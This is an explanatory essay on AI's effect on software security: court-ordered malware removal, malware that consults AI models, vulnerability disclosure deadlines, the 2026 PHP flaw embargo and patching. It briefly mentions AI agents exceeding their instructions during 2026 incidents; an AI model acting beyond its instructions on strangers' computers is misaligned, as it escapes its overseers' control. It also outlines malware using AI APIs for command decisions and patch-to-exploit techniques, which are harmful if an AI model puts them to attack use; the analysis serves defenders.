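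American courts have since allowed more careful versions. In April 2021 the FBI got a warrant to remove web shells, small programs that let an intruder back in, from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers whose owners had not found them. It did not patch the flaw that had let the intruders in, or look for other malware. In August 2023 it took control of the Qakbot botnet, in which it had identified more than 700,000 bots, and sent the bots an uninstaller. In January 2025 it announced that it had removed PlugX, a spying tool used by Chinese state hackers, from about 4,200 American computers. It did this with PlugX's built-in command for deleting itself, which it tested before sending.

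Deleting known malware is fairly safe because the program is much the same on every machine. Patching is riskier because a patch changes software that the owner relies on and may conflict with something else on the machine, but unlike deletion, it keeps the next intruder out.

In October 2026, OpenAI published *Patch the Planet*, a plan for handling dangerous flaws found with AI. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI asked whether governments or operators who have lost administrative access to a system should patch it through the flaw itself. The question covers only systems that they own or have permission to manage, whereas Welchia patched machines without their owners' permission. But OpenAI also sketched a future in which permanent scanning of the whole internet would either alert a site's owner or patch the system directly. Patching directly would require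 an answer to the problem of consent.

Owners could consent to repairs in advance, for example in a contract with a hosting company, as people already do when they accept automatic updates. For abandoned devices, a court order with a tested and reversible fix seems more defensible. An AI agent could examine each machine and adapt the repair to it, which Welchia could not do. But because agents exceeded their instructions in the 2026 incidents, any agent sent into strangers' computers would need very close supervision.

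### Malware that consults an AI model

Some malware now queries an AI model while it runs, which makes it dependent on a company that could refuse to answer. Google's threat researchers reported in November 2025 that a Russian state group had used such a program against Ukraine. The program queried an open-weight Qwen model, hosted on Hugging Face, for the Windows commands it needed to collect documents. In February 2026 Google described another program, HONESTCUE, which requested code from Google's own Gemini and ran it in memory.

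CLOSEDQUORUM, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers, takes this dependence furthest. Cisco's security research group, Talos, discovered it, and *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes how it works. The program asks as many as four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, to choose from a limited set of actions, and carries out the one with the most votes. The attacker needs no command server to send it orders, so the police would have none to seize.

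The AI companies could cancel the malware's keys without a court order. *When command and control moves into model APIs*, by the consultant Neely (2026), adds that refusals and rate limits could also interrupt it. But defenders need all four companies, which are in China, France and the United States, to stop answering the malware, while the attacker needs only some of them to continue. Defenders faced the same imbalance with Conficker's domain lists. So far CLOSEDQUORUM is more a design than a threat, since the public version contained dummy keys and Talos has not confirmed any use in a real attack.

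NIK C2, which Talos found on an active server in October 2026, is more conventional and probably more dangerous. The program steals passwords, records keystrokes and can lock the screen for ransom (Raghuprasad, 2026, *NIK C2*). A built-in command lets the attacker send any request to OpenAI's models through the victim's computer, for instance to sort through stolen data, so the request reaches OpenAI from the victim's internet address. If OpenAI revoked the API key, the attacker would lose this command but keep all the other functions. Defenders would need an ordinary takedown to stop those, and the program has three sets of fallback servers to survive one.

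Cancelling the key may not stop the analysis, because the malware can fall back on its victims' OpenAI keys, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*.

Using AI also leaves traces. Malware that calls an AI service usually contains the service's address, the text of its prompts and sometimes a key. Talos searches for these traces with CAIRN, a free toolkit that Fetterman presents in *Introducing CAIRN* (2026). A key found in several samples can link them to the same attacker, and the company that issued it can look up what else the account did. Attackers also leave prompt logs on their own computers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs that Talos collected from attackers' machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini.

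### Taking down a downloaded model

CAIRN also has a search for malware that runs a model locally and so has no key to cancel. Removing the model from a download site would prevent new downloads from that site, but existing copies would keep working, so defenders would need another target. Mirai's code similarly remained in use after its creators were arrested.

Defenders could target the computing power that attackers need. To run a capable model, an attacker has to rent the hardware or break into a machine that has it. A company that rents out graphics processors can disconnect a customer, as carriers disconnected McColo. A botnet might run its model on only some of its machines, like the worm that Guan and colleagues built. If 20 out of 1,000 machines ran the model for the rest, defenders could disable the botnet's reasoning by finding and disconnecting those 20. This approach will be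 less effective if cheap devices can share the work of running a model, as television boxes did in Anthropic's test.

A botnet that makes money also usually keeps some communication link that defenders can trace or block, because a thief has to get the stolen data out and an extortionist has to collect a payment. A worm released only to do damage needs no such link. If it also ran its own AI model, seizing its author's servers would achieve nothing, and defenders would have to clean the machines one by one.

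At the median rate of clean-up, a machine infected with Conficker stayed infected for about two years on average. To contain a worm that doubles every three days, people would have to clean infected machines in about four days on average. They would certainly act faster against a worm doing visible damage than they did against Conficker, which had lost its operators, but they would have to be more than a hundred times faster, including on devices whose makers no longer issue patches.

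## Why do researchers give software makers a deadline before publishing a flaw?

Researchers set a deadline to give the software maker time to write a patch and a reason to finish it. A maker told about a flaw privately, with no deadline, has little reason to hurry, while immediate publication would alert attackers before users can protect themselves. Users stay exposed during the wait, so the arrangement works only if few other people find the flaw, those who know about it keep quiet, and attackers need some time to turn the finished patch into an exploit.

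### Silence, threats and full disclosure

In the early 1990s, people who found a flaw usually told the software's maker or CERT/CC, a response team that the US Defense Department had funded after the Morris worm. CERT/CC generally published a warning only when a patch was ready, however long that took. Discontent with slow makers led to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where researchers posted flaws immediately (Ozment, 2005).

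Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, and that administrators who also knew could at least switch off the vulnerable program. Embarrassment also made companies act. Critics replied that most attackers could not find flaws themselves, and that full disclosure gave them instructions. In October 2001, after Code Red and other worms exploited published flaws, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy".

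Some companies threatened the researchers instead. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard warned a small group called SnoSoft that it could face prosecution under US copyright law over a published exploit, then backed down within days. In 2005 Cisco tried to stop Michael Lynn from describing a flaw in its routers at a conference. He quit his job and gave the talk anyway, and Cisco took him to court the same day.

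Every security product had its own names for flaws, so people on both sides could not always tell whether they were discussing the same one. In January 1999 David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a common list, and in September MITRE launched it as CVE, with 321 entries.

### From 45 days to 90

CERT/CC adopted a more open policy in October 2000. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced on Bugtraq that the centre would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Luening (2000), in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*, emphasised the pressure this put on companies. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) suggested that the change might end a fight of more than a decade, and noted that CERT/CC would still not publish exploit code. The centre has kept the 45-day deadline, but its *Vulnerability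 Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions, for instance when attackers are already using a flaw or when fixing it means changing a technical standard.

In July 2014 Google founded Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including its competitors', and gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's monthly patches were due, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month Google added a grace period, so Project Zero may now hold back the details if the maker can release a patch within 14 days after the deadline. If attackers are already using the flaw, makers get only 7 days.

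The team also changed its rules to give users time to install patches. It originally published the details as soon as a patch was out. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days in every case. Under the current rule, which Willis (2021) announced, it waits 30 days after a patch that meets the deadline. If a maker released a patch on day 20, the details would have come out on day 20 under the original rule and day 90 under the 2020 rule, but would come out on day 50 now. Every report the team sends includes the deadline, so the maker knows it from the start (Project Zero, 2019).

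Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy* cites Project Zero's figure that software makers met the deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported. Nobody knows how many they would have fixed without a deadline, and many of the makers were large companies with staff to fix flaws.

Some finders set no deadline. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, sets no strict timeline. OpenAI may still publish if attackers are exploiting the flaw or if the maker does not respond or act diligently. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expects its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. Having no deadline suits overworked volunteers, but a company that replies and then works slowly will feel less pressure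 than it would from Project Zero.

### Bounties, standards and the law

Software makers also began to pay for private reports. Netscape offered a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw, in 1995. Mozilla followed in 2004, Google in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) points out that buyers who want to exploit a flaw will almost always pay more than the software's maker. A bounty is therefore most likely to attract people who would rather not deal with criminals.

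Two international standards describe how software makers handle reported flaws, but neither sets a number of days for doing so. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advice to users, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and repairing the flaw in between.

Researchers also face less legal risk than they once did. Since 2016, an exemption from US copyright law has let them bypass software locks on many devices to look for flaws. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy binds only prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

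### Why a maker may wait

A maker pays the whole cost of writing a patch, but its users suffer most of the damage while the flaw stays open. Suppose that finishing a patch in *t* days costs the maker $900,000/*t*, because a faster job takes more programmers away from other work, and that each day of delay costs users $1,000 in expected damage. The total cost is

900,000/*t* + 1,000*t*

which is lowest at 30 days. But if the maker bears only a ninth of the damage, through lost customers and bad publicity, its own costs are lowest at 90 days. In this example, a maker that bears a share *λ* of the damage takes 1/√*λ* times as long as would be best for everyone.

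The threat of publication gives the maker a reason to finish the patch on time, because publishing an unpatched flaw would bring more attacks and angrier customers. The threat is most useful if nobody has to carry it out, since users suffer when a maker misses the date. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body, such as CERT/CC, that chooses the waiting period. Makers in the model typically release patches later than is best for society if left alone, so the public body should shorten the period to hurry them. A longer wait does not always produce a better patch.

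Evidence from real software makers also links disclosure to faster patching, though there is some doubt about whether disclosure is the cause. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) examines how disclosure affects both makers and attackers. In a related 2010 study, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang estimated that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that chance were constant over time, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40.

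The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering, plotted the team's 2001–2003 data and did not find the expected advantage for publicly disclosed flaws. A simple plot can mislead, because if researchers keep the most dangerous flaws private and makers fix those first, private reports will seem to produce faster fixes than they do. The 2010 estimate is more convincing because it took severity into account, but it still relied on comparing flaws that people had chosen to handle differently.

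Publication also affects attackers, but both sides of the old dispute oversimplified how. In 2006 Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. When a maker patched an unpublished flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, whereas patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. A patch can therefore alert attackers to a flaw that nobody has published.

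### Will somebody else find it first?

A 90-day wait does little harm if nobody else finds the flaw during that time. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated how often others do, using 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 supplied by a private group that looks for flaws to exploit. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the full 14 years.

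Herr and colleagues got higher figures from the records of software projects. At least two parties had independently reported 340 of 2,679 serious flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android phones. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones. These figures correct the first version of the study, from which Naked Security reported 15% to 20%. That version had wrongly counted some duplicates, including repeated reports from Google's own automatic testing system.

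Much of the gap arises because the studies covered different kinds of flaws. BUSBY wanted flaws it could use to break into computers, and its specialists may have looked where others did not. Chrome and Android attract many bounty hunters, who often use similar tools and so find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues also counted cases in which Google's testing system and an outsider found the same flaw.

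Ablon and Bogart's use of medians also makes rediscovery look rarer. Their 5.76% and 0.87% are medians across time periods, and in many short periods nobody found anything. For 30-day periods the median was zero, although outsiders did find some of the flaws. Their survival figures suggest a higher risk. Among the 127 exploits with usable dates, the average life was 6.9 years, and a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months. If outsiders discover flaws at a constant rate, that average means they find about 13% in the first year and 3.5% in the first 90 days. The yearly figure is close to Herr and colleagues' overall rate.

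Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and said nothing. Hanno Böck, who writes about computer security, objected that nobody could know the true rate of rediscovery without seeing every other group's secret flaws. Herr and colleagues could count second reports only until a flaw was patched, because hardly anyone reports a flaw after that. So their figures are probably too low, even for rediscovery by honest researchers.

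At these rates, other people would probably find between 4 and 20 of every 100 serious flaws before a 90-day deadline expired. That is a real risk to users, but publishing all 100 on the first day would expose them to far more attackers.

If flaws are very rarely rediscovered, looking for them may not be worthwhile. Eric Rescorla, an American security engineer, raised this doubt in 2005, arguing that finding a flaw does little good if no attacker would have found it. Ozment answered with Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, in which just under 8% of flaws had more than one independent finder. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) later used rediscovery to measure how hard it was to find flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. It concluded that finding and patching flaws had made it harder for attackers to find others.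 When rediscovery is more likely, waiting to patch a flaw is more dangerous, but the patch is also more valuable.

### Keeping the secret

In spring 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the same flaw within days of each other. The flaw, later named Heartbleed, had been in the OpenSSL encryption software for years and let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers. OpenSSL's maintainers had planned to release a patch on 9 April. When they heard of the second discovery, they released it on 7 April because they could no longer assume that the flaw would stay secret.

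An embargo becomes harder to keep as more people need to know. If 50 organisations share a secret and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. In June 2017 Project Zero told processor makers about Spectre, which, like the related flaw Meltdown, let programs read data they should not see. The companies agreed to stay silent until 9 January 2018, far beyond the usual 90 days, because processor makers, operating system developers and cloud companies all had to prepare fixes. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them making a large and unusually urgent change. The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed both flaws the next day.

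Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, reports that Project Zero now publicly names the maker, the product and the deadline within a week of telling the maker about a flaw. Companies that build the affected software into their own products can then prepare for a patch. Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change. Attackers get no exploit from an announcement without technical details, but they do learn where to look. Herr and colleagues had made a similar point about Microsoft's malware scanner, where a series of published flaws led other researchers to suspect there were more.

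### From patch to exploit

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) showed that a computer could do much of the work of turning a patch into an exploit.

In their example, a program receives a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that many bytes of memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so any result of 2³² or more starts again from zero. If an attacker sends 4,294,967,294, the program adds 2, gets zero and reserves no memory for the data that follows. Only three of the 4.3 billion possible inputs cause this error, so random guessing would rarely find one. The patch adds a check that the result is larger than the original number. An attacker who reads the patch can tell exactly which inputs are dangerous, because they are the ones that fail this check.

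Brumley and colleagues' system looks for new checks of this kind. It works out the conditions an input must meet to reach a check and fail it, then uses a mathematical solver to find such an input. It tries the input on the old version to confirm that it causes the error. The system produced exploits from patches for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and in the fastest case in under 30 seconds. It took about 24 hours for 80% of Windows computers to check for a new patch. The team warned that the first people to receive a patch could use it to attack most of those still waiting.

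The system handled only flaws that a maker had fixed by adding a check on the input, and its "exploits" were inputs that triggered the error and might only crash the program. Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that a working attack takes five steps and the system had automated one of the easiest. The attacker still had to deliver the input to the vulnerable code, get round memory protections and adapt the attack to different versions of Windows. BUSBY's specialists, who started from a flaw they had found and not from a patch, took a median of 22 days to build a full exploit.

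But Errata Security still expected that, even without any such system, somebody would probably have a working exploit for a major flaw within 24 hours of the patch. The discoverers of the flaw that the Blaster worm used had refused to publish any details, so the post's author and his colleagues at another security company worked them out from Microsoft's patch so that they could detect attacks. Blaster appeared less than four weeks after that patch. Project Zero's extra 30 days can delay attackers who need a written explanation of a flaw, but not those who can work it out from the patch.

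## Does coordinated disclosure still work when AI finds the flaws?

Coordinated disclosure can still get a dangerous flaw fixed in private, but AI has made it much harder to rely on a flaw staying secret for long. Several teams using similar models can find the same flaw within days, and a small hint may be enough to lead another team to it. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites, tested the process in 2026.

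### From a suspicion to a working attack

PHP's developers had known about part of the problem since 2024. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer working for the Foundation saw the first signs that year while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. PHP limits the memory that each page request may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data half-finished and later treat it as complete, which corrupted its memory. The team suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit this but found no way to.

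Every possible fix had a drawback. One might break existing websites, another might give attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third would have required changes to many extensions written by other people. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames how the team made decisions and its shortage of people. Because one of PHP's own developers had found the flaw, no outside researcher was holding the team to a deadline.

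On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began examining PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that offers AI-assisted security reviews to open-source projects. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Zorz reports. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack that let a stranger run code on a PHP server. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and on 24 August the security firm Wiz reported further ways to exploit it. Wiz also found a second flaw, in which a fatal error could leave PHP using memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

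The three reports in 13 days were not fully independent. Calif was using OpenAI's model in OpenAI's programme, so two of the finders had pointed much the same tool at the same target. That makes the timing less surprising, but it is little reassurance, because attackers can also get capable models and have an obvious reason to try them on PHP.

The August reports ended the indecision. Several people worked on the repair full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock, and they had it ready after ten weeks. According to a Foundation board member cited in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), close to 100 companies and projects were preparing under the embargo. The Foundation judges that this arrangement worked well until two days before the planned release on 22 October.

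### The last day of the embargo

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the CVE numbers of the two flaws began circulating online, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score but no technical details. One person who posted them on the forum Hacker News later apologised. They had wanted to warn other PHP users and did not know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

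The PHP team brought the release forward by a day. It did not publish immediately because distributors, who turn PHP's source code into installable packages, were still preparing theirs. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, at around 20:00 UTC. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes they helped outsiders work on exploits.

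At 07:41 UTC the next morning, Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, published patched copies of PHP, which anyone could then compare with the old version. The official release followed at 13:40 UTC, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency, as cited in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Hundreds of websites, including government ones, went offline that day while their owners waited for the patch or installed it.

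Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release. He said other security companies had confirmed attacks, much was already public, and the rules of coordinated disclosure allow early publication in such a case. Nils Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that the companies had reported only probing and that Chainguard had not consulted the PHP team. Barnes sided with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing, so no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it.

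Six hours is not long, and nobody has shown that an attacker used them. But in the advance notice in its *News Archive* (2026), PHP had reserved the right to release early if details leaked or attacks began, which left that decision to the PHP team. If each of 100 participants can decide separately when to release, the most worried one sets the date for everyone. Broadcom (2026), which also sells secured software packages, held its versions back until the official release and still published them within an hour.

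### Did anyone rebuild the exploit before the patch?

The PHP team examined several supposed exploits that circulated on the night of the leak and had not found one that worked by the time the patch came out. Some news reports gave the impression that attackers were already breaking into PHP servers before then, but an attempt is weaker evidence than a break-in. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) attributes a sighting of attempts to Amazon.

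There is better evidence that a defender rebuilt the attack with AI. Lorenc says that on 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and a leading AI model, which it had asked only to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. He also says building an exploit took little effort. This is the company's own account, but Chainguard received the full details the next day and could confirm that some of its findings matched the original report.

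So an exploit probably existed outside the original group before the patch, though there is no good evidence that criminals had one. A hint that a flaw exists matters as much as the model used to find it. Because Chainguard knew that PHP contained a critical flaw, it knew where to spend its effort and that the search would probably succeed. Project Zero's early announcements give everyone a similar hint, so Schneier's doubts about them look more justified now than they did in 2025.

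Attackers began using the flaws soon after the release. By 28 October they had attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026).

### What the patch could not reach

The patch covered only PHP 8.2 and later, because the project no longer maintains older versions. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 disclosed an unsupported version, while only 85,000 were running the newest releases from before the emergency patches. Many servers don't disclose their version, and some of the old ones may have received fixes from other suppliers. Even so, Cisco's Talos group estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get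 a patch.

The PHP team made basic fixes for three unsupported versions, but in a form that mainly helps people who build PHP from its source code, which the owner of a forgotten website is unlikely to do. For such sites the embargo only postponed the danger, because attackers learned of the flaw when it was published and the owner would not fix it.

The repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical vulnerabilities on 19 November, including one left over from the October fix. An attacker who studied the first patch closely might have found the gap before PHP released the second.

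Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, considers the process in some ways a model, but one that broke down at the end. That seems a fair description of the ten weeks of joint work, in which rival companies shared a dangerous secret and most of the web got a patch before any known break-in. But the worst failure came at the beginning. The team could have used the two years after 2024, when AI models were much less likely to find the flaw, to repair it carefully. The last day's leaks would then have mattered far less.

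### How long a secret lasts

Rediscovery used to be rare enough to justify a 90-day wait. A simple model shows how sensitive that judgement is. Suppose that other people find a flaw at a constant rate, and that the average wait until the next finder is *m* days. The chance that somebody finds it within *t* days is then

*P* = 1 − exp(−*t*/*m*)

Ablon and Bogart found that a flaw had about a 5.7% chance of being rediscovered in a typical year, which corresponds to an average wait of 17 years and a 1.4% chance of rediscovery within 90 days. Herr and colleagues gave the highest of the older estimates, about 20% in three months for Android, which implies an average wait of roughly 400 days. If AI cut the average wait to 30 days, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days would be 95%.

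| Average wait for the next finder | Found within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 400 days | 2% | 7% | 20% |
| 30 days | 21% | 63% | 95% |

Nobody has measured an average of 30 days for rediscovery. That figure doesn't seem unreasonable for PHP in the summer of 2026, but PHP is a poor guide to software that few people examine. The PHP case is also well known partly because several teams found the same flaw, and flaws that only one team finds attract less attention. According to Wiz, the flaw had gone unnoticed for more than a decade before that. The rate of rediscovery depends on the models available and how many people use them to examine the program, so it can rise sharply within a year.

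Other people who find the flaw may be honest. If only one finder in ten is an attacker, it takes 300 days on average for an attacker to find the flaw, and the chance that one finds it within the 90 days falls to 26%. That is still about eighteen times the old 1.4%, and each honest finder is another person who might leak the secret.

Shortening the embargo reduces users' exposure more than proportionally, because attackers have less time both to find the flaw and to use it. If an attacker took 30 days on average to find the flaw, a 90-day embargo would leave users exposed to a secret attack for about 62 days on average, while a 30-day embargo would leave them exposed for about 11.

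An embargo should therefore last only as long as it takes to write the patch and prepare its release, though none of this favours publishing a flaw on the first day. Delays while a report sat unread or a finished patch waited for a convenient date used to do users very little harm, but when others can rediscover the flaw quickly, these delays are the most dangerous part of the process.

### Worthless reports, then too many good ones

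Maintainers have to read a report before they can repair anything, and AI has made reports very easy to write. Most of the first wave described flaws that did not exist. curl, a small open-source program that transfers data in billions of devices, was among the worst affected projects. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI output and that only about one report in twenty described a real vulnerability. In earlier years, more than one in seven had.

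A fabricated report can look professional, describing a plausible attack and citing functions that do not exist. Generating one takes a minute, but disproving it may take several volunteers an afternoon. Stenberg began banning people who sent them. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bounties to remove the incentive for sending reports in bulk. This discourages careless reporters but also takes away a reward that had attracted good ones.

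Meanwhile, people who understood the tools were getting good results. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible errors he had found with AI, and the project made about 50 fixes as a result. These corrected real errors, though most were small bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

By 2026 many projects were receiving more valid reports than they could handle, the opposite of curl's problem. Between July and mid-October the PHP team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid developers. One of them reads each report and tries to reproduce it before anyone gives a verdict. Broadcom's team for Spring, a popular set of tools for building Java programs, fixed 211 CVEs across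 35 projects in under ten months. Lorenc says Chainguard has been working through hundreds of disclosures a day.

Even a modest overload can cause a project to miss disclosure deadlines. Suppose a project can investigate ten reports a week and receives twelve. After a year it has a backlog of about 100, and a new report waits ten weeks before anyone investigates it. With a 90-day deadline, that leaves less than three weeks for the repair. The project can sort reports by apparent severity, but fabricated reports usually describe critical flaws too.

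AI can help here by removing duplicate reports and testing whether a claimed attack works, and PHP uses it for both. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI has security engineers check the findings and help write patches. This is the right division of labour because it makes the people who produce the reports responsible for checking them. However, Patch the Planet covers only the projects in the programme and doesn't address reports from anyone else.

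### The catalogue fills up

The number of CVE entries published in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, or roughly 300 a day. That is about twice as many as in the whole of 2025. The count overstates the growth in danger, because some projects now assign a CVE number to almost any bug that could conceivably affect security. But somebody may still have to work out which products each entry affects and whether an organisation uses them.

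The CVE programme was already fragile before this surge. MITRE runs it under a US government contract that nearly lapsed in April 2025 before CISA extended it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a separate US agency, adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries in its own database. It fell behind in early 2024, and in April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every entry and began prioritising flaws that attackers were known to use and those in the most important software.

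This weakens the last step of disclosure, publication, which is meant to tell users what they need to fix. An entry without product details may never trigger an alert in the tools that companies use to check their systems. An attacker with an AI agent doesn't need the catalogue, because the agent can read the patch.

Cisco has responded by grouping flaws, so that one entry can cover several. If a single update fixes ten related flaws, a network administrator needs to know about the update, and nine more entries only add work. Grouping becomes a problem if a later update fixes only some of the flaws, or if attackers start using one of them, because people can't refer to individual flaws separately. It works best for flaws that share both a cause and a patch.

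### Competing remedies

OpenAI drew a five-stage plan from its experience with PHP. First, maintainers and a few partners confirm the flaw, build a patch and test it by asking leading AI models to bypass it. Second, organisations that need time to prepare get a head start, which a hosting company might use to test a temporary protection. Governments join third, and a wider circle of distributors and operators joins fourth, once the patch and the schedule are settled. Fifth, after the release, the participants help users install the patch.

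The plan bases early access on an organisation's role in protecting others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant would get only the information its job requires, and the maintainers would make the final decision. The incomplete October repair supports the plan's emphasis on testing a patch by attacking it before release. The plan's weak point is that the number of recipients grows. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak rises from about 10% with ten recipients to 63% with a hundred, so the fourth stage needs to be very short. OpenAI has not set the length of the embargo and has asked maintainers and others for advice.

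Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, has defended a process in which people stay in charge. The PHP case gives this position some support. Choosing between a repair that breaks websites and one that makes servers easier to crash requires a judgement about what users can tolerate, and that choice remains even if a model writes both patches in an hour. But people were also in charge in 2024, and they could not decide. The PHP team has since begun moving from consensus to majority decisions, which may speed up the next repair more than any AI tool would.

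Others want shorter deadlines. The arithmetic supports them when a maker could finish a fix quickly but has other priorities. It is less convincing for a flaw like PHP's, because a 30-day deadline would have made the details public in September, about six weeks before a fix was available. A short default deadline with extensions for makers who can show progress would fit both cases, though somebody would have to judge the progress.

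Another proposal is to move more development out of public view. Open-source projects usually publish each change as they make it, and an AI model monitoring those changes can recognise a security repair long before the official release. PHP's team prepared its patch privately, and the patch stayed secret for most of the ten weeks. Closing off whole projects would have much greater drawbacks, since outside reviewers would lose access too, and attackers could still analyse finished programs. Chainguard's early release revealed the repair in a finished program.

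Some companies already give selected customers patches before everyone else. Broadcom says it sent patches to its most critical infrastructure customers during the week of the PHP release. A power company may well deserve protection before a photo-sharing site. But every early patch also reveals how to attack those who don't have it, so the head start has to be short and the recipients few. The same trade-off arises when AI companies give vetted defenders early access to their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

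### When there is nothing to install

All these remedies depend on someone being able to write a patch within weeks. News emerged in early December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

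If one program uses cryptography incorrectly, its maker can usually fix it like any other flaw. A weakness in the underlying method is much harder to fix, because thousands of products rely on the same method to communicate. Experts have to agree on a replacement and test it, and then both ends of every connection have to support it. In 2005 researchers showed that SHA-1, a common way to produce digital fingerprints of files, was weaker than its designers had intended. The US government plans to finish phasing out SHA-1 at the end of 2030. New software also can't protect old messages that a spy has already recorded in encrypted form, because the spy can keep them until there is a way to read them.

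An embargo would have to last for years in such a case, and very few flaws would stay secret that long. Even if the average wait for another finder were a year, the chance of rediscovery during a five-year replacement would be over 99%. Yet publishing the details at the start would give attackers a method that nobody could block.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser answered the call for a pause in her December essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is strongest for work on replacement methods, which defenders can do in public without revealing how to break the old ones. Her argument leaves open how much the companies must disclose to convince the makers of thousands of products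 to switch.

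## Can patching keep up when exploits take hours?

Patching can keep up where software updates itself, as browsers and most phones do. It falls behind in organisations that have to test each patch, plan downtime and work out which machines need it. This work often takes weeks, while an attacker with a capable AI model may need only hours to turn a patch into an exploit. Attackers have so far used only a small share of the flaws that AI has found, so an overloaded team can still do well by first fixing the flaws attackers are most likely to use.

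### How patching became routine

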